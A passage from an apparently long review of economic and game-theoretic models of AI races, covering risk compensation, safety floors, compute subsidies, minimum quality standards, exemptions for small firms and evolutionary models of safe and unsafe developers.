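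The two-firm example shows how much the formula matters. Suppose each firm also has an established business, which counts as one extra unit of performance when the firms divide the prize but creates no danger. Both firms now choose p = A − 2, or zero if A is below 2, so neither takes any risk until A exceeds 2. Each firm's safety is 0.67 when A is 4 and 0.56 when A is 10. The firms are cautious at first because they have something to lose, but each discovery gives them less reason for caution.

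Safety work can fail to make AI safer even without competition. The essay *Notes on risk compensation* considers a single AI lab that chooses its capabilities C after outsiders have done an amount S of safety work. The lab survives with probability e^(−C/S). Its payoff is C + k if it survives and 0 if there is a catastrophe, so k measures how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The lab's best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is less than k. If k is 0, the chance of survival is about 37% however much safety work there is. If k is 1, the results are as follows.

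| Safety work (S) | Capabilities (C) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% |

Each increase in safety work makes the lab better off by its own standards, so the lab is not making a mistake. The essay gives aeroplanes as an example. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But later safety work made flying much safer, and the essay predicts the same pattern in most fields, with a little safety work raising the number of accidents and a lot reducing it.

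The evidence from other fields is mixed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no compensation, though the evidence for it is especially strong in NASCAR racing. *Notes on risk compensation* concludes that compensation is probably only partial in most cases, partly because people take time to respond. This delay also makes the effect hard to measure, because a study that ends too early will miss it. In AI, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds partial compensation in its model, where labs respond to more productive safety work by racing faster.

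### The performance boundary

A firm can use a safety discovery to increase performance only if higher performance is within its reach. Modeling Cooperation calls the level at which further performance becomes prohibitively expensive a performance boundary. Firms at this boundary can in practice use a safety discovery only to become safer.

In the two-firm example, suppose no firm can go above a performance of 10. While A is below 10, discoveries have no effect on safety. Above 10, both firms stay at the performance ceiling and each one's safety is A/(A + 10), which is 0.67 when A is 20 and 0.9 when A is 90. The web app shows the same pattern: small discoveries have no effect on safety until safety becomes easy enough to produce that firms reach the ceiling.

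Oddly, small discoveries may therefore help most when firms care little about safety. Such firms already push performance to the boundary, whereas more careful firms are holding back and a discovery lets them hold back less.

In the example, suppose that a disaster costs each firm 1 in addition to the lost prize. These more careful firms choose p = A/5 instead of p = A, and each one's safety is 0.83. Now let A rise from 10 to 20. The careless firms of the original example stay at a performance of 10, and their safety rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The careful firms double their performance from 2 to 4, and their safety doesn't improve until A passes 50, when they too reach the ceiling. The careful firms are still safer throughout this range, but an extra discovery improves safety more among the careless firms.

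Whether AI labs are near the boundary therefore matters. A reader of *Notes on risk compensation* objected that labs were not holding back much for safety and might never do so, in which case safety work is simply good. The essay's author agreed that labs were showing little restraint at the time, but thought there was a good chance this would change as systems became more dangerous. Modeling Cooperation also notes that the model ignores the possibility that a safety discovery encourages researchers to develop new technologies, which pushes the boundary outwards. Some risk compensation would then return, though probably less than among firms far from the boundary.

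### What a safety floor does in the two-firm example

Suppose a regulator requires each firm to have a safety level of at least 0.8, so p can be at most A/4. A firm whose rival chooses A/4 would prefer to choose A/2, so the floor binds and both firms stay exactly at it. The chance that both avoid disaster rises from 0.25 to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.125 to 0.32. As in the Armstrong race, the floor is a commitment device. Each firm gives up performance that was only useful for taking share from the other.

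Risk compensation still happens under the floor. When A rises, both firms raise their performance until their safety is back at 0.8. The next table shows this with the performance ceiling of 10.

| Safety knowledge (A) | Performance without a floor | Chance that both avoid disaster | Performance with a floor of 0.8 | Chance that both avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.64 |
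| 10 | 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.44 | 5 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.64 | 10 | 0.64 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.81 | 10 | 0.81 |

Between A = 10 and A = 40, discoveries make unregulated firms safer but only make regulated firms more capable. Regulated firms are always at least as safe as unregulated ones, but safety research would seem to have stopped working over this range if judged by its effect on their risk. By A = 40, the floor no longer makes any difference.

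A regulator who wanted discoveries to reduce risk would have to raise the floor as knowledge improved, or limit performance instead. For example, a permanent cap of 2.5 on performance has the same effect as the floor when A is 10. When A reaches 40, each firm's safety under the cap is 0.94. But the example is biased in favour of strict rules because the prize stays the same size however good the technology becomes. If better AI were also worth more to its users, they would gain from the extra performance that the floor allows and lose that gain under a permanent cap.

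The floor helps even if it binds only one firm, as long as the other firm knows about it. The regulated firm chooses A/4. Its rival responds with A/2, half of what it would choose without any floor, because a firm facing a less capable competitor has less to gain from taking risks. The chance that both avoid disaster is 0.53. The regulated firm's expected payoff is 0.18 and its rival's is 0.36, both higher than the 0.125 each had before. In the Armstrong race, the only team bound by a floor could lose everything, but here the regulated firm keeps a third of the prize. How much a firm loses by restraining itself alone therefore depends heavily on whether second place is worth anything.

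### Which discoveries reduce risk?

The web app has other examples in which safety research lowers risk. In one, the discovery doesn't scale with performance. It makes a modest system safer but helps little with a more ambitious one, so a firm has less reason to pursue higher performance. Based on the single-lab case, *Notes on risk compensation* similarly recommends safety work on medium-capability systems that labs were going to deploy anyway, though it adds that there are other good reasons to work on the safety of the most capable systems.

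Modeling Cooperation also reports that improving only the leader's safety can reduce risk, and that helping the laggard can too when the leader is at a performance boundary. These results don't hold in every model. In the two-firm example without a ceiling, suppose both firms start with A = 1 and one privately makes a discovery that raises its A to 8. That firm chooses a performance of 4, and its safety rises to 0.67. Its rival, whose methods haven't improved, raises its performance from 1 to 2 to keep up, and its safety falls to 0.33. The chance that both avoid disaster falls from 0.25 to 0.22. Sharing the discovery would return the chance to 0.25.

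Risk compensation also appears in races between states. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. It finds that if states are not yet deploying the riskiest versions, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the benefit of making those versions safer. Like firms below the performance boundary, these states can still move to more dangerous versions.

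### The price of compute

In the example above, developers receive safety knowledge from outside and pay nothing for performance, although performance increases risk. Real developers have to pay for both safety and performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines whether a government or a cloud provider could make AI safer by changing the price of computing power, or compute. In its model, developers buy compute and divide it between safety and performance.

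Each developer buys an amount Xₛ of compute for safety and Xₚ for performance, both at price r. These produce

performance p = BXₚ^β and safety s = AXₛ^α p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task. The exponents α (alpha) and β (beta) measure how well safety and performance scale with compute. The last exponent, θ (theta), is the strength of the safety-performance trade-off. If θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. It could also be zero or negative, for instance if customers only wanted self-driving cars that were both capable and safe.

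Here s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so the probability is s/(1 + s). The two-firm example is a special case in which the odds are A/p. As in that example, a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its expected payoff is

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ),

where q is its chance of winning, σ (sigma) is the probability that there is no disaster, and d is what a disaster costs it. In the main version of the model, every developer can cause a disaster, and σ is the product of the developers' separate probabilities of avoiding one. In the other version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

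When developers are identical, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute makes AI safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Cheaper compute has the opposite effect. To see why, suppose a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If safety and performance both scale with the square root of compute, α/β is 1. A developer's probability of avoiding a disaster, if it starts at 0.8, would then fall to 0.74 if θ were 2, stay at 0.8 if θ were 1, and rise to 0.83 if θ were 0.5. In equilibrium the developer may also change how it splits its spending, but the direction of the effect is the same.

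By this result, the common argument that slowing AI down would make it safer holds if safety needs a growing share of resources as systems become more capable. Nobody has measured θ for the kind of disaster the model describes. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improve similarly as the models grow, which suggests that cheaper compute might sometimes improve safety. But the study they cite measured the number of parameters, not compute, and a model that scores well on today's harmlessness tests could still be dangerous in other ways.

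Paying for inputs also changes the effect of a safety discovery. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, part of a series that works through simpler versions of this model, sets θ to zero, so higher performance doesn't make a system more dangerous. In this version, a rise in A increases both safety and performance. A rise in B increases performance but leaves safety unchanged, because a developer that put some of its savings into safety would protect its rival as much as itself and would fall behind in performance.

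### Why a subsidy to a careful firm can backfire

Now suppose the price of compute can differ between developers. Jensen and colleagues find that, if disasters harm developers, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the probability of a disaster arbitrarily small. Its rivals can then hardly compete, so it can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap compute on safety. This result assumes that the prize is fixed. A developer that wanted a more powerful system for its own sake would keep pursuing performance even without serious rivals.

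A smaller subsidy can reduce safety, since it may intensify the race without ending it. Subsidising the more productive developer is often better than subsidising its weaker rival, because helping the leader takes pressure off it, while helping the rival makes the race closer. When every developer can cause a disaster, however, this is true only if the trade-off is strong enough. If the trade-off is weak, subsidising the leader leads the weaker developer to cut corners on safety. In one example with a very strong trade-off, where one developer is twice as productive as the other and the subsidy halves the price of compute, the best policy is to subsidise neither developer.

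It seems natural to subsidise the developer that takes safety most seriously. Jensen and colleagues test this with two meanings of "safety-conscious".

Under the first meaning, a safety-conscious developer believes that safety is expensive, so its estimate of A is low. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the safety-conscious developer is better when its rival believes that safety is almost free, but subsidising the rival can be better when the rival is only somewhat overconfident. If every developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the safety-conscious developer isn't reliably better, even when the difference in beliefs is large.

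Under the second meaning, a safety-conscious developer expects a disaster to cost it more, so it has a higher d. For many parameter values, it is then better to subsidise the less careful developer. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper by one of its authors, explains that subsidising the careful developer may lead its rival to take more risks to catch up, while the careful developer will not take on as much extra risk if its rival gets the subsidy.

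These findings are less certain than the formulas for the Armstrong race. Jensen and colleagues could not solve their model algebraically, so they computed equilibria for a finite set of parameter values and accepted a claim if it held for all of them. They call these claims robust observations rather than strict mathematical results. In the model, developers also choose only once and cannot enter or leave the race.

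*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* concludes that changing prices alone does not look like an especially promising way to improve safety. It would probably be much better to make a subsidy depend on what the developer does, for example by giving a discount to developers that pass a safety audit. A developer can spend all the money from an unconditional subsidy on performance. An audited discount works more like a minimum safety standard that developers are paid to meet, though someone must still measure safety.

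## Product markets: what a quality standard does when customers value safety

In most of the races described so far, safety attracts no customers, but buyers sometimes pay more for a safer product. A hospital, for example, would pay extra for a diagnostic system that makes fewer dangerous mistakes. Economists studied minimum standards in such markets decades before anyone modeled an AI race.

Economists who model product markets treat safety as one kind of quality, and they usually judge a standard by total surplus, the buyers' gains plus the firms' profits. By that measure, a standard can make products safer and still do harm, because the extra safety may cost more than buyers think it is worth.

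### When buyers can't see quality

In *Quacks, lemons and licensing* (1979), Hayne Leland studied markets where sellers know how good their product is and buyers don't. All sellers then get the same price, which depends on average quality. If that price is too low for the sellers of the best products, they leave. Average quality then falls, which lowers the price and drives out the next-best sellers too.

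The blog Healthcare Economist sets out Leland's equations. Sellers' qualities range evenly from 0 to 1, and a seller of quality q needs a price of at least R(q), which rises with q. If every seller up to quality q* takes part, the quantity on sale is q* and average quality is q*/2. The market settles where the best remaining seller is just willing to sell:

R(q*) = p(q*/2, q*),

where p is the price that buyers will pay for that average quality and quantity. A floor L removes every seller below it, so the quantity becomes q* − L and average quality becomes (q* + L)/2.

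As an invented example, let R(q) = q, and let the price be twice the average quality minus half the quantity on sale. This market disappears without a quality floor, and adding one brings it back. Without the floor, if every seller up to quality q took part, the price would be q/2, but the best of them would need q.

| Floor | Qualities on sale | Price | Buyers' gain | Sellers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
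| None | None | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 to 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The total is highest with a floor of 1/3, which is just enough to bring in the best sellers. A higher floor only removes sellers whose products are worth more than they cost. Sellers as a group would still prefer a floor of 1/2, because the smaller supply raises the price. Leland concluded that an industry setting its own standard would probably set it too high, and the example shows one reason why.

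People usually worry that AI companies would write standards that are too weak. In Leland's model, sellers can't change their quality, so those above the minimum standard pay nothing to comply. AI companies would have to spend money or give up performance to comply, which gives them a reason to want a lower standard.

Leland's case for a floor also assumes that better sellers need a higher price. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger found that if opportunity costs instead fall as quality rises, such markets don't generally undersupply quality and licensing isn't always desirable. According to Healthcare Economist, Leland accepted that certification would probably be better even where a floor helps. Certification gives buyers information about quality without removing any sellers.

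### When firms compete on price

A minimum quality standard can help even when buyers see quality perfectly. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) studied firms that choose their quality first and then their prices. Higher quality requires a larger fixed cost, such as research, but doesn't make each copy more expensive to produce.

Two firms in this position offer different qualities, one high and one low, because identical products would start a price war. Suppose a regulator sets a minimum standard slightly above the lower quality. The low-quality firm has to improve, which makes the two products more alike and price competition stronger. The high-quality firm already meets the standard, but it improves too, to widen the gap again. It can't restore the whole gap because each improvement costs more than the last. Prices therefore fall relative to quality,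 every buyer gains, and more people buy.

Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, use a standard set of assumptions about buyers and costs that makes the size of these effects easy to calculate. A buyer values a product of quality s at θs, where θ (theta) ranges evenly across buyers, here from 0 to 1. Suppose that developing quality s costs a firm s²/200 per potential buyer, and that extra copies cost nothing. If the firms' qualities are s₁ and s₂, with s₁ the higher, price competition leads to

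p₁ = 2s₁(s₁ − s₂)/(4s₁ − s₂) and p₂ = s₂(s₁ − s₂)/(4s₁ − s₂).

Both prices have the quality gap s₁ − s₂ as a factor, so they would fall to zero if the products were identical. Without a floor, the firms choose qualities of 25.3 and 4.8. With a floor of 6, the lower-quality firm raises its quality to 6 and the higher-quality firm raises its quality to 25.5. The price per unit of quality falls from 0.43 to 0.41 for the better product and from 0.21 to 0.20 for the other.

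As in the Armstrong race, the minimum standard affects even a competitor that already met it. Here, though, the higher-quality firm improves to stay different from its rival. Its response is small in this example, and most of the improvement comes from the lower-quality firm.

### When firms compete on quantity

Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards Under Cournot Competition*, kept the fixed costs but changed how firms compete. After choosing their qualities, firms decide how much to supply, and the market sets the prices. In this model, a mild minimum standard always lowers total surplus.

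Napel and Oldehaver derive the same result with the assumptions above. Quantity competition leads to

p₁ = s₁(2s₁ − s₂)/(4s₁ − s₂) and p₂ = s₁s₂/(4s₁ − s₂).

Identical products of quality s now sell for s/3 instead of zero. Offering similar products hurts profits less, so firms choose qualities that are closer together to begin with. In the example, they choose qualities of 25.2 and 9.0. The next table compares floors that are each between a fifth and a quarter above what the lower-quality firm chooses on its own. Surplus and profits are per potential buyer.

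| | Price competition, no floor | Price competition, floor of 6 | Quantity competition, no floor | Quantity competition, floor of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher quality | 25.3 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 25.3 |
| Lower quality | 4.8 | 6 | 9.0 | 11 |
| Lower product's price per unit of quality | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Share of people who buy | 79% | 80% | 73% | 72% |
| Buyers' surplus | 4.32 | 4.66 | 4.02 | 4.22 |
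| Firms' combined profit | 2.60 | 2.40 | 2.22 | 1.94 |
| Total surplus | 6.92 | 7.06 | 6.24 | 6.16 |

The result reverses because the lower-quality product's price per unit of quality moves in opposite directions under the two kinds of competition. Under price competition it is (s₁ − s₂)/(4s₁ − s₂), which falls as the products become more alike. Under quantity competition it is s₁/(4s₁ − s₂), which rises, so some people stop buying. Buyers still gain as a group, but by less than the firms lose.

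Both products become safer in Valletti's example, so the standard does not backfire, but the improvement costs more than it is worth to the buyers and firms.

It isn't obvious whether quantity or price competition better describes AI. Napel and Oldehaver suggest reading quantity competition as firms committing to capacity and then setting prices. An AI company is closer to that description if it must reserve data centres long in advance, and closer to Ronnen's model if it can serve any number of customers at its posted price.

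Firms may also collude. Napel and Oldehaver show that a floor makes collusion harder to sustain under quantity competition, and that this benefit can outweigh the loss Valletti found. They report that earlier work on price competition found a floor makes collusion easier if quality raises fixed costs and harder if quality raises unit costs.

### When each unit of a better product costs more

Crampes and Hollander (1995), in *Duopoly and quality standards*, returned to price competition but let quality raise the cost of every unit. An AI company faces a cost like this if it runs an extra safety check on every query. According to Napel and Oldehaver, a minimum standard in this model helps if it narrows the quality gap between the firms, which it does for a wide variety of cost functions. But if the higher-quality firm's unit cost doesn't rise sufficiently faster than its rival's, that firm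 may raise its quality so much that the gap widens. Total surplus can then fall, with losses for the higher-quality firm and for buyers who care little about quality.

The usual result appears in a simple case where a unit of quality s costs s²/2 to produce, buyers' values of θ are spread evenly over an interval of length 1, and everyone buys. If a floor makes the lower firm raise its quality by 0.1, the higher firm raises its own by a third as much. The lower firm's profit rises by about 4%, the higher firm's falls by about 13%, and total surplus rises. Moving costs from development to production therefore doesn't by itself reverse Ronnen's result. Whether the result reverses depends on how steeply unit costs rise with quality.

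A floor can lower average quality when buyers also prefer one firm or the other for reasons unrelated to quality. In *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, Garella (2003) found that the higher-quality firm in such a market responds to a floor by lowering its quality. The number of firms also matters. In *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, Pezzino (2006) found that a floor raises average quality among three firms that compete on quantity, in contrast to earlier results for more than two firms that compete on price.

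According to Napel and Oldehaver, if a product has a basic benefit that doesn't depend on its quality, a floor raises total surplus under price competition only if that benefit is small compared with the benefit that depends on quality. This limit matters for AI because much of what customers pay for in an AI system may have little to do with its safety.

All of these models take the minimum standard as given, but firms can influence it. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, show that if the high-quality firm can commit to a quality level before the regulator acts, the regulator sets a weaker standard and welfare falls. An AI company that publishes safety commitments ahead of legislation could similarly weaken the standard and reduce welfare, even if it keeps those commitments.

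### Stricter limits for established AI companies

The minimum standards discussed so far apply equally to every firm. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (*Safety vs. Performance*, 2024) model an AI market where an established company faces a stricter safety limit than a new one. They expect this difference because regulation often targets the models that take the most resources to train, and the public is more likely to notice failures in a widely used system. They ask how much data the new company needs to match the established one's performance.

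In the model, every input has one answer that is best for performance and another that is best for safety. Each company labels a share α of its training data with the performance answers and the rest with the safety answers, then trains a linear regression on all of it. The more the two answers differ, the harder it is to satisfy both aims.

With unlimited data, the trained model's answers are a weighted average of the two. Write L for the average squared difference between the performance answers and the safety answers. The trained model's safety violation, its average squared distance from the safety answers, is then α²L, and its performance loss is (1 − α)²L. A company that must keep its violation at or below τ (tau) chooses α = √(τ/L), which leaves a performance loss of

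(√L − √τ)².

More data can't reduce this loss, because it comes from the safety limit. A new company with no safety limit can label all its data for performance. Its loss shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−ν), where N is its amount of data and ν (nu) measures how quickly data helps. It therefore catches up with a finite amount of data, proportional to

(√L − √τ)^(−2/ν).

For example, suppose L = 1 and ν = 0.34, an estimate for language models that Jagadeesan and colleagues use. If the established company's limit tightens from 0.64 to 0.36, its performance loss rises from 0.04 to 0.16. The new company then needs about 1/59 as much data as before to match it.

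When the established company has little data, its safety limit gives the new company no significant advantage, so both need similar amounts. As the established company's data grows, the amount the new company needs grows more slowly. In a middle range, a 16-fold increase in the established company's data raises the new company's requirement only about 8-fold. Beyond that range, more data for the established company has almost no effect on how much the new company needs.

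The advantage shrinks if the new company also has a safety limit, even a looser one. Suppose the established company has unlimited data. The new company then needs about 8 times as much data each time the difference between the two companies' best achievable performance losses halves, or about 15 times as much once the difference is smaller. If both face the same limit, no finite amount of data is enough.

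These results give rates of growth and leave out constant factors, so a real company can't use them to work out how much data to collect. They also depend on a conflict between safety and performance. If the same answers were best for both, a safety limit would not lower the established company's performance or give the new company an advantage.

### What happens when small firms are exempt

Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that strict rules for dominant companies can increase competition but also start a race to the bottom on safety. In the example above, both companies would ignore safety if there were no standard, and each would have a violation of 1. Suppose a regulator limits the established company to a violation of 0.36 and exempts the new one, which has enough data to bring its loss down to 0.1. The new company then performs better, and in the model all users choose the best performer.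 All users therefore end up with a violation of 1, the same as with no standard.

A limit of 0.64 would have worked better. The established company's loss would have been only 0.04, so the new company could not have overtaken it, and users would have stayed with a system whose violation was 0.64. Tightening the standard for one company can therefore make the product people use less safe. Similarly, in the Armstrong race, a safety floor on only the leading team can let a less careful rival win.

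The model also suggests a problem with exemptions based on how much data or computing power a company uses. An exempt company can match its rival with fewer resources because it uses none of them on safety. It could have the best-performing system on the market and still be below the threshold, even though regulators may assume that companies below it have weaker systems. A threshold based on performance or number of users would cover the company sooner. The EU's Digital Services Act, which Jagadeesan and colleagues cite, places heavier duties on online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users.

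In Ronnen's model, exempting small firms from a minimum quality standard could remove its whole benefit. The higher-quality firm meets the standard anyway, so the benefit depends on making the lower-quality firm improve. If that firm is small enough to be exempt, neither firm changes anything. An exemption would also undermine the standard in Leland's model, because it would let low-quality sellers back into the market.

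There is still a case for treating small firms differently, because more competition could benefit users in ways that a single measure of performance doesn't capture. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that real users care about different tasks, so a new company might attract some of them by specialising, without overtaking the established one overall. They leave open whether the new company would survive in the long run. Their model covers a single moment, so it can't show whether an exemption that ended as the company grew would avoid the safety problem.

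### Harm to people outside the market

Jagadeesan and colleagues don't calculate welfare, and the other models measure it mostly as gains and losses to buyers and sellers. Ronnen adds that the case for a minimum standard is stronger when high-quality products also benefit other people, and gives safety products as an example.

This can change whether Valletti's floor is worthwhile. In the example of quantity competition, if each product sold harms outsiders in inverse proportion to its quality, the floor of 11 reduces the total harm by about 11%. The floor is then worthwhile if, without it, each lower-quality product does more than about 1.6 of harm, compared with its price of 2.5. Under price competition, the floor of 6 reduces the harm by about 13%, even though slightly more people buy.

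That calculation adds up separate harms from separate products. A disaster that harms everyone is harder to fit into a product market. Buyers might pay for a system that makes fewer mistakes in their own work, but each would bear only a tiny part of a worldwide disaster and so has little reason to pay to prevent it. If buyers paid nothing for that kind of safety, and firms ignored the risk to themselves, the higher-quality firm in Ronnen's model would have no reason to exceed the minimum standard, and both firms would provide exactly what the law required. A regulator could not use buyers' willingness to pay to decide how high that minimum should be.

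## The repeated race between safe and unsafe developers, and how a standard is enforced

In most of the models so far, developers work out their best response and choose once. In *To regulate or not*, Han and colleagues instead describe a many-round race in which developers learn by copying whoever is doing well. Unsafe developers risk only their own winnings. They mainly find that regulation helps when the risk of disaster is in a middle range and can do harm when the risk is low. Han and various coauthors have since used the same race to compare ways of enforcing safe conduct.

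### Strategies that spread by copying

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which successful strategies become more common. According to Han, it began in 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed contests between animals. Payoffs stand for reproductive success in biology and for commercial success among firms. Strategies spread among firms because they imitate each other.

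In the simulations of Han and colleagues, a population of 100 developers meet in pairs to race. From time to time, developer A compares its average payoff f_A with the payoff f_B of another developer, and copies it with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))),

where β (beta) measures how strongly success influences imitation. If β is 0.1, A copies a developer that earns 10 more than it does 73% of the time, and one that earns 10 less 27% of the time. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random. The output is the share of time that the population spends on each strategy.

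When players in a large population choose between two strategies by copying more successful players, they tend to adopt the one that earns more against an even mix of both. Game theorists call this strategy risk-dominant. If the game has two equilibria, the population usually reaches the one in which everyone plays the risk-dominant strategy.

Copying requires no foresight, so it is a questionable description of how the largest AI companies behave. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) acknowledge in *Both eyes open* that such companies may be more forward-looking and learn less by imitation, but they still consider a model based on copying a useful first approximation. Such a model probably suits the wide market for AI applications better than a race between three or four leading laboratories.

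### Three regions in a short race

Two developers race to complete work that takes W rounds at speed 1. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays a cost c in each round. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at speed s, which is greater than 1, so it finishes in W/s rounds. In each round, the two share a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they finish together.

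A developer that has been unsafe in every round loses everything with probability p. If it was unsafe in half of its rounds, the probability is p/2. The rival keeps its own earnings.

When the race is short, the prize is worth far more per round than the market benefit. If we ignore b and c, the average payoffs per round are then as follows.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
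| Safe developer | B/(2W) | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p)sB/W | (1 − p)sB/(2W) |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if B/(2W) is greater than (1 − p)sB/(2W), which means that

p > 1 − 1/s.

To find which strategy spreads, add up each row. Safety is risk-dominant if B/(2W) is greater than (1 − p) × 3sB/(2W), or

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two limits are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, unsafe play spreads and is also better for the developers as a group. Between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe play still spreads, although the developers would all earn more by being safe. Above 0.78, safety spreads by itself.

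The next table gives one example from each region, with the market benefit and the cost of safety put back in. It uses values from the paper's simulations: a prize of 10,000, 100 rounds, b = 4 and c = 1.

| Probability of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Lone unsafe developer | Its safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 0.6 |

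At 0.6 this is the prisoner's dilemma from the background section. Above about 0.67, a developer with a safe rival prefers to be safe too, so the game becomes a stag hunt. Both developers being unsafe is still an equilibrium even at 0.9, because a lone safe developer gets almost nothing. The claim that safety needs no help above 0.78 therefore depends on developers learning by trial and imitation. A few firms stuck in the unsafe equilibrium might still need a rule to leave it.

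More competitors enlarge the middle region. With N developers in each race, the lower limit stays the same and the upper limit becomes 1 − 1/(NHs), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For five developers and s = 1.5, the upper limit is 0.94. A larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer, which then wins the race.

Retaliating against an unsafe rival doesn't help in a short race. Han and colleagues add a conditional strategy, which is safe in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. Strategies like this sustain cooperation in many repeated games. In a short race, however, an unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round, and the conditional developer never catches up because it only matches the rival's speed after that.

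### What a safety standard does in each region

If a regulator bans unsafe play and enforces the ban perfectly, both developers earn 51 whatever the risk. At a risk of 0.6, the ban raises each developer's payoff from 30.8 to 51. At 0.9, it usually changes nothing because safe play has already spread. At 0.2, it lowers the payoff from 61.6 to 51. The ban still makes the technology safer, but it also delays it, and developers lose more from the delay than they gain from the added safety. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

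A less strict standard can be better than a ban. Suppose the rule requires developers to be safe in at least a share m of rounds, and both do exactly that, since a slightly faster rival would otherwise take the whole prize. Ignoring b and c again, each developer's payoff is proportional to

(1 − p(1 − m)) × (m + s(1 − m)).

The first factor is the chance of avoiding disaster and the second is speed. When s = 1.5, developers do best with no standard if p is below 0.25, with a standard that requires safety in every round if p is above 0.5, and with a partial standard in between. At p = 0.4, for example, they do best if they must be safe in three-quarters of the rounds. The calculation is original to this report, since Han and colleagues compare only developers that are always safe, always unsafe or conditional.

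The case against regulating low-risk technology depends on how the model values time. Payoffs are averages per round, so finishing in two-thirds of the time is as good as winning a prize 1.5 times as large. That makes sense if a developer can start another equally valuable race as soon as one ends, or if society gains a lot from having the technology early. If developers cared only about their total winnings from one race, two safe developers in the example would each earn 5,100, while two unsafe ones would each expect about 4,107 at a risk of 0.2. The low-risk region would almost disappear, and safe development would need outside support at nearly any risk up to 0.67.

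An example in *Both eyes open* shows how heavily speed counts in the model. Bova and colleagues imagine language models with a disaster risk of around 50% and a speed advantage of around 4 for developers who skip precautions. The lower limit is then 0.75. The assumed risk is below that, so in the model accepting an even chance of disaster is better than slowing down. They conclude that regulation would mainly produce over-regulation in this case, though they call the example purely illustrative.

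The comparison also counts only the developers' payoffs. In the example with a risk of 0.2, an unsafe developer loses 77 per round from a disaster. If outsiders also lost more than 53 from it, about 70% as much, the ban would be worthwhile overall.

A regulator who accepts the model still has to know which region the industry is in. Han and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, which is that nobody can predict a technology's effects well until it is widely used, and by then it is hard to control.

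### How the result changes in a long race

When the prize is far enough away, developers care mainly about what they earn in each round. With a million rounds and the same prize as before, winning adds only about 0.01 per round. Two safe developers each earn 1 per round and two unsafe ones each earn 2(1 − p), so safety is better for the group when p is above 0.5.

Retaliation now works, because an unsafe developer has only a brief advantage over a conditional one. The conditional strategy is risk-dominant over unsafe play when p is above 0.25. The dilemma is therefore reversed when p is between 0.25 and 0.5, where safety spreads although developers would earn more by taking risks.

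| With s = 1.5 and no monitoring | Short race | Long race |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe play is better for the group | below 0.33 | below 0.50 |
| Safety spreads | above 0.78 | above 0.25 |
| Problem in between | too little safety | too little risk-taking |

Han and colleagues conclude that in the long race, a regulator may need to encourage risk-taking. A minimum safety standard does not help there, because it either requires what developers already do or prevents them from taking risks that would benefit them.

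This reversal depends on a doubtful assumption in the payoff formula. A conditional developer that turns unsafe in response to its rival bears no risk of disaster, even though it then plays unsafe in almost every round. If it bore the same risk as its rival, the conditional strategy would be risk-dominant only when p was above 0.5. Safety also becomes better for the group at that threshold, so there would be no dilemma.

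When monitoring catches an unsafe developer, the developer loses only that round's market benefit. This loss is tiny compared with the prize in a short race, but it is a powerful deterrent in a long one. If an unsafe developer has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, always being safe is risk-dominant at every level of risk, even below 0.33, where two unsafe developers would still earn more than two safe ones. Han and colleagues therefore recommend controlling speed in short races and paying close attention to the level of monitoring in long ones.

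### What if the disaster is shared?

Han and colleagues test the assumption that risk is private by letting a disaster also destroy some or all of a safe rival's payoff. The limits for a short race do not change, because a safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left for a disaster to destroy.

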